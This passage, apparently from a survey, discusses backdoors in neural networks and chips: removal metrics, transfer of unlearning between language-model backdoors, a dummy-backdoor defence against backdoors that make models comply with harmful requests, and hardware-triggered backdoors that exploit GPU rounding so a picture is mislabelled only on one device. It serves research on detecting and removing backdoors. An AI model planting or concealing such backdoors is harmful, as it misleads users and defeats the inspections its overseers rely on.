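fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before),

where ASR is the attack success rate and accuracy is measured on clean inputs. A repair that cut attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 90% would score 0.9 × 0.947 ≈ 0.85. By the same measure, restoring the right key to an otherwise intact chip would score 1, because it stops all the errors that the wrong key caused and does no harm.

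On a set of traffic-sign classifiers, a simple method that deletes weights scored 0.52, while one that corrects the network's internal activity as it runs scored at least 0.94. The second method had first been trained on 288 classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. It also leaves the backdoor in place and tries to counteract it on each input.

SEAM, another TrojAI method, trains the network on randomly labelled clean data until both its ordinary skill and its backdoor disappear, then on a small set of correctly labelled data to try to restore the skill. It reportedly works better than earlier defences on images and text. This is somewhat surprising because in *BaDExpert*, training on wrong labels ruined a classifier's accuracy but hardly weakened a natural trigger. The difference may be due to the extent of the training, or to the fact that nobody had planted that trigger. In either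 case, a drop in ordinary accuracy does not prove that a backdoor has gone.

Reese and colleagues conclude that no one yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model. The programme's methods reduced the danger, but a defender could not be sure that no backdoor remained.

### Removing one backdoor to weaken another

Two studies from 2026 found that defenders can affect a backdoor whose trigger they don't know by removing another whose trigger they do know. Both methods rely on the two backdoors sharing some internal mechanisms.

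Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six language models from three families, using eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the text to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove a backdoor, the researchers put its trigger into ordinary texts and trained the model to continue as if the trigger were not there.

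In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor, or either of the two that changed letter case, also suppressed the French one. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. When the researchers trained the same model on ordinary texts without triggers, all the backdoors survived. The suppression therefore came from training with a known trigger rather than from extra training in general. This fits *Sleeper Agents*, where ordinary safety training failed to remove the backdoors.

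Bouger and colleagues suggest that removal spreads from one backdoor to another when both removals require similar changes inside the model. To measure this, they give the model inputs that contain the second backdoor's trigger, and record how much each component's activity changes after each removal. If d_i(c) is the change in component c after removal i, the distance between removals i and j is

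Σ |d_i(c) − d_j(c)|, summed over all components.

For a model with three components, changes of (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.3) are 0.2 apart, while (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9, 0) are 1.8 apart. Removing one backdoor tended to remove others that were close to it by this measure.

The two backdoors that produce fixed sentences still worked nearly every time after backdoors from other classes were removed. The best-known backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* also produces a fixed sentence, so the method might do little against it unless the defender's known backdoor was of a similar kind. Even between "BOB" and "ALICE", removing one affected the other more than the reverse.

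*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* assumes that the defender knows the attacker's aim but not the trigger. In the main experiments, the aim was to make a model comply with harmful requests. The defender adds a "dummy" backdoor with the same aim and a trigger the defender chooses, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests even when that trigger is present. The researchers used 200 examples for each stage. They tested the method against three kinds of unknown trigger (a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure) in three families of models. It substantially reduced the success of the unknown backdoors and left the models about as useful as before.

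The researchers had reason to expect this. They measured the average change each trigger caused in a model's activity and compared the directions of these changes, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 between some triggers of different kinds. The researchers acknowledge that part of this similarity may arise only because the backdoors produce similar answers.

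Whether the defender's assumption holds depends partly on the attacker's aim. A company that releases a chatbot can guess that an attacker might want harmful answers, but it is less likely to guess that someone wants the model to agree with wrong suggestions about capital cities. A defender who guesses wrong may still succeed, because in experiments by Bouger and colleagues, removing one backdoor sometimes removed another that caused quite different behaviour. But these results are not yet enough to predict reliably whether removal will spread to an unknown backdoor.

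An engineer reasoning from hardware trojans would probably not have thought of this defence, because two trojans in a chip normally have separate gates, and disabling one leaves the other working. Backdoors in a trained model can share mechanisms, since the same training shapes all of them and can reuse mechanisms the model already has.

### Which inspection ideas carry over from chips

Comparison with a reference has been the most useful idea for both chips and models, although it needed major changes for models. Khilar uses several clean versions to learn what normal differences look like, and the activation-matching method trains a new reference. Neither requires exact agreement, whereas a chip designer's equivalence check does. Both papers trace their techniques to earlier research on neural networks, so this is more a resemblance between the fields than a case of borrowing.

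Equivalence checking itself has not carried over from chips to neural networks. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the model's answers, so there is no reference function F that the fine-tuned model should match exactly. Even with a suitable F, today's solvers could not prove a match for every possible input to a network with billions of weights.

The advice to avoid look-alike cells has a closer counterpart in models, because it asks the designer to prepare for an inspection before anyone suspects a trojan. Bouger and colleagues propose a similar precaution, in which a model's developer plants controlled backdoors during the main training and removes them later, in the hope of weakening any that an attacker added. A chip designer can list the look-alike cells in advance and leave them all out, but the model's developer can't list the backdoors an attacker might plant and so has to choose the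 controlled ones without knowing which would help.

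## When the trigger depends on both chip and model

A chip designer checks the circuit and a model's buyer checks the weights, but the user's answers come from the two running together. Several groups therefore argue for judging chip and model as one system. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2024) used a dormant hardware trojan to challenge the assumption that the chip running a model can be trusted. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors split between a chip and an image classifier, and *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to language models.

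Official advice has moved in the same direction. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (New Zealand's NCSC), joint guidance from eight national cyber agencies, covers data, models, software and hardware as parts of one supply chain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends that every AI system come with a list of its components, including a section on the system as a whole. The list is voluntary, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, it links to an inventory of hardware parts only where one exists. Even a complete inventory would show which chip and model an organisation uses, but not how they behave together.

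A trigger can depend on both chip and model even when nobody has tampered with the chip. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered image classifiers so that a chosen picture got one label on one ordinary graphics chip and a different label on another.

### One model, several functions

Two chips can get different results for the same sum because they round as they go and may add the numbers in a different order. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.004, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.1, −0.1 and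 0.2, whose sum changes in its last bits when the second and third numbers are swapped.

A graphics chip (GPU) splits a long sum into groups and adds them in parallel. Different GPUs use different routines, so they group the numbers differently. Möller and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix of 100 rows and 100 columns in which every entry is 0.01. The squares of the 10,000 entries should add up to exactly 1. Two Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the H100, gave

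A100: 0.99999994

H100: 0.99999905

The results differ by less than one part in a million, and neither is exactly right.

To include this effect, Möller and colleagues write a model's output as f(x; h), where x is the input and h is the hardware. (This h has nothing to do with the value h(x) that reaches a locked part of an accelerator.) With the weights fixed, each h gives a slightly different function. The difference matters to a user of an image classifier when the highest-scoring class changes:

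label(x; h₁) ≠ label(x; h₂).

This rarely happens by accident. If a picture scores 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", an error in the seventh digit cannot change the answer.

Language models are more exposed because they make a new choice for every token, and each choice affects the ones that follow. If one token in 500 changed between two GPUs, a 1,000-token answer would differ somewhere with probability 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested three untampered models using 16-bit numbers, with random word choice turned off. The text differed between at least one pair of GPU types on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the task. Accuracy can change too. Yuan and colleagues ran one 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems under 12 combinations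 of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (how many inputs the hardware processes together), and its accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

A fuller definition of h would include the software and its settings as well as the chip. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) kept the hardware the same and switched between two 16-bit number formats. The switch changed the output text for between 49% and 100% of prompts.

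### Backdoors that depend on the hardware

The attacker in the study by Möller and colleagues supplies or tampers with a model but never touches the chips. The victim runs the model on more than one kind of hardware, for example a cheap GPU during development and a faster one in production. The attacker wants the model to mislabel a particular picture on only one kind. If the error occurred in production, someone investigating it on the development machine would see the right label.

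The researchers ran three common image classifiers (ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a vision transformer, or ViT) on five Nvidia device configurations: an H100, an A100, an A100 divided into virtual parts, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. For each pair of configurations, they made 100 attempts, each with a randomly chosen target picture. An attempt succeeded if the two configurations labelled that picture differently.

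With 32-bit numbers, average success for each device was 94–98% on the ViT and 100% on EfficientNet. It was also 100% on ResNet, except for the whole A100 and the divided A100, which each averaged 75%. Both succeeded every time with their three other partners but never with each other, because their results on ResNet were bit-identical, so there was no difference to exploit. On the other two models their results differed, although they use the same chip. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

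In tests by Yuan and colleagues, switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers reduced the accidental variation in the same model's mathematics scores from nine points to zero. But the backdoors worked almost as reliably with 32-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

A harder test required one device to give the wrong label while all the others gave the right one. The success rate was at least 90% in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and device. It was 64–69% in the other three, which were the ViT on the H100, the A40 and the RTX 6000.

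The attack's success rate fell as the number of target pictures rose from one to five. It stayed above 50% for up to four pictures, and Möller and colleagues call the attack ineffective for larger sets. The target pictures were unrelated, so the results do not show whether a group of similar pictures would be easier to attack. By contrast, a trojan key in a locked accelerator affected a large share of a whole class. A buyer can find that failure by testing a few dozen ordinary pictures, but can find a hardware-triggered backdoor only by testing the target picture on the right device.

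Whether the hardware is the trigger, as Möller and colleagues call it, depends on what counts as the system. For someone who distributes a model file, the hardware is outside the system and is part of the condition that activates the hidden behaviour. If someone has installed the model on one machine, the hardware h never changes, and only the target picture makes the error appear. The hidden behaviour needs both the picture and the device, so a description of the model alone leaves out part of the trigger.

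### What removed these backdoors

Möller and colleagues tested four changes an owner might make. The first was to add random noise to the input. The backdoors kept working with noise of up to about a thousand times the smallest step the number format can represent, but their success rate fell quickly beyond that. The second was to change the batch size. Depending on the model and the pair of devices, the success rate stayed near 100%, fell to around 50% or 20%, or fell almost to zero, so an owner could not rely on changing the batch size to stop a backdoor.

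The other two were mixed precision, which does some of the arithmetic with shorter numbers, and fine-tuning on clean pictures. The table shows the share of backdoors that still worked.

| Change | ViT | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One fine-tuning step | 5.98% | 0.34% | 0% |
| Two steps | 2.24% | 0.11% | 0.20% |
| Three steps | 0.62% | 0.22% | 0% |

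One training step on only 256 pictures disabled the backdoor, whereas the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived full safety training. This is probably because any change to the weights easily disturbs a backdoor that depends on differences in the last digits, whether or not the training includes the target picture. Möller and colleagues recommend changing the weights in this way before using the model.

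The researchers counted a backdoor as working if the two devices still disagreed about the picture, so the fine-tuning figures don't show how often fine-tuning restored the correct label. If fine-tuning made both devices give the same wrong label, the backdoor would count as gone even though the picture was still misclassified.

An owner could also try to make every device compute the same function, so that h no longer matters. Cooper and colleagues did this for the linear layers of language models, which do most of the arithmetic, by fixing the order of the additions. Those layers then produced bit-identical outputs on three generations of Nvidia GPU in all seven test cases. The complete models also produced the same text on all three GPUs for 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, and for the twelfth the text differed on only one problem.

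Cooper and colleagues wanted reproducible results and did not test their method against backdoors. The method might not be enough to stop them, because other parts of the model, such as attention, still depended on the GPU. Möller and colleagues traced the differences between devices through their altered classifiers by running the first layers on one device and the rest on another. In ResNet and EfficientNet, small differences accumulated over many layers. In the ViT, the first layer often contributed most, but on some pairs of devices that layer gave identical results, and the backdoors worked just as often. Removing the largest source of differences may therefore leave enough of them for a backdoor to use.

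### Is the hardware a key?

A locked chip computes F_L(x, k), and a model on a GPU computes f(x; h). In both cases, a value that the user does not supply with the input selects one of several functions. If k or h changes, the same input can give a different answer.

The differences between GPUs are a side effect of making each one fast. Unlike k, h was never meant to be secret or to control access. A lock also has a right key, but no GPU's rounding is the "right" one. The A100 came closer to 1 in the matrix example, but that does not make the H100 faulty.

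A wrong key and a change of GPU also produce different kinds of error. In the simulated accelerators, a wrong key added a large error to a few values and left the rest alone. Changing the GPU can slightly alter most values. When Cooper and colleagues compared the results of an existing 32-bit method on different GPUs, 88–99% of the output numbers differed in each case where the devices disagreed, but by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. Such small errors are nearly always harmless until someone makes a model sensitive to them, whereas a wrong key can do damage in an ordinary model.

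An attacker also has far less choice over h, because a victim may own only two or three kinds of GPU, while a lock with a long key has an enormous number of wrong keys. The attacker therefore has to fit the model to the victim's hardware, rather than fitting the key to the model as the foundry does.

Hardware differences can be deliberately turned into a lock. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop thieves from running stolen models. They derived a "fingerprint" from a device and used it to scramble the model's weights, so that only matching hardware could restore them. One fingerprint, based on rounding errors, was the same on different GPUs of one type with the same software version, but changed if either the type or the version did. Another, based on the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to do repeated additions, has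 at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, so a thief could try them all. Clifford and colleagues warn that none of their mechanisms provides security by itself.

They also describe an earlier scheme, the Hardware Protected Neural Network, which trains the weights to work with a secret key stored in a trusted chip. On a chip without the key, the weights do not compute the intended function. In these designs, as in a logic lock, the designer knows the one correct match. The hardware-triggered backdoor also depends on a match between model and device, but the match produces the unwanted behaviour.

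### A trojan key after a model update

The trojan key in the accelerator study also depends on a match with the model. Xu and colleagues searched for each key using one particular trained network. They did not test a key with a different model, so what follows is an inference.

A wrong key affects a picture only if it corrupts the value that the picture sends to the locked part. A model update can change that value, but the key still corrupts the same set of values as before. Suppose the key corrupts values from 2.0 to 2.5, and an update changes the values for four pictures as follows:

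| Picture | Value before | Error before | Value after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 2.1 | yes | 1.7 | no |
| Second car | 2.4 | yes | 2.6 | no |
| Truck | 1.8 | no | 2.2 | yes |
| Frog | 0.3 | no | 0.4 | no |

The update has moved the trigger from cars to trucks. If the truck's value had stayed at 1.8, the update would have removed the trigger for all four pictures. The update also changes the layers after the locked part, so an error that used to change a label may become harmless, or a harmless error may start to change a label.

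The effect probably depends on the size of the update. A little fine-tuning might shift the values slightly and leave most of the cars inside the band. If so, a trojan key would be more durable than a hardware-triggered backdoor, which one step usually removed. If the owner trained a new network from a different random starting point, the neuron that runs on the locked circuit might respond to something unrelated to cars, and the key would probably lose its selectivity. The key could still lower accuracy in general, which is what Liu and colleagues designed their 2021 multiplier lock to do for many networks.

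Because the trigger depends on both chip and model, the foundry's key may harm a different class, or none, if a customer loads a model whose weights differ much from those used in the foundry's search. Updating the model does not reliably fix the problem, though, because the wrong key stays in the chip and can interact with every later model. An owner who has counted errors for each class needs to repeat the count after each update, on the chip that will run the new model.

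Testing combinations takes more work than testing parts. An organisation with three models and five device configurations has eight things to inspect separately but 15 pairs to test, or 45 combinations if it also uses three number formats. It can reduce the number of combinations by standardising its hardware and settings. It still has to inspect the parts, because testing a combination may reveal a wrong answer without showing whether the key, the weights or the rounding caused it.
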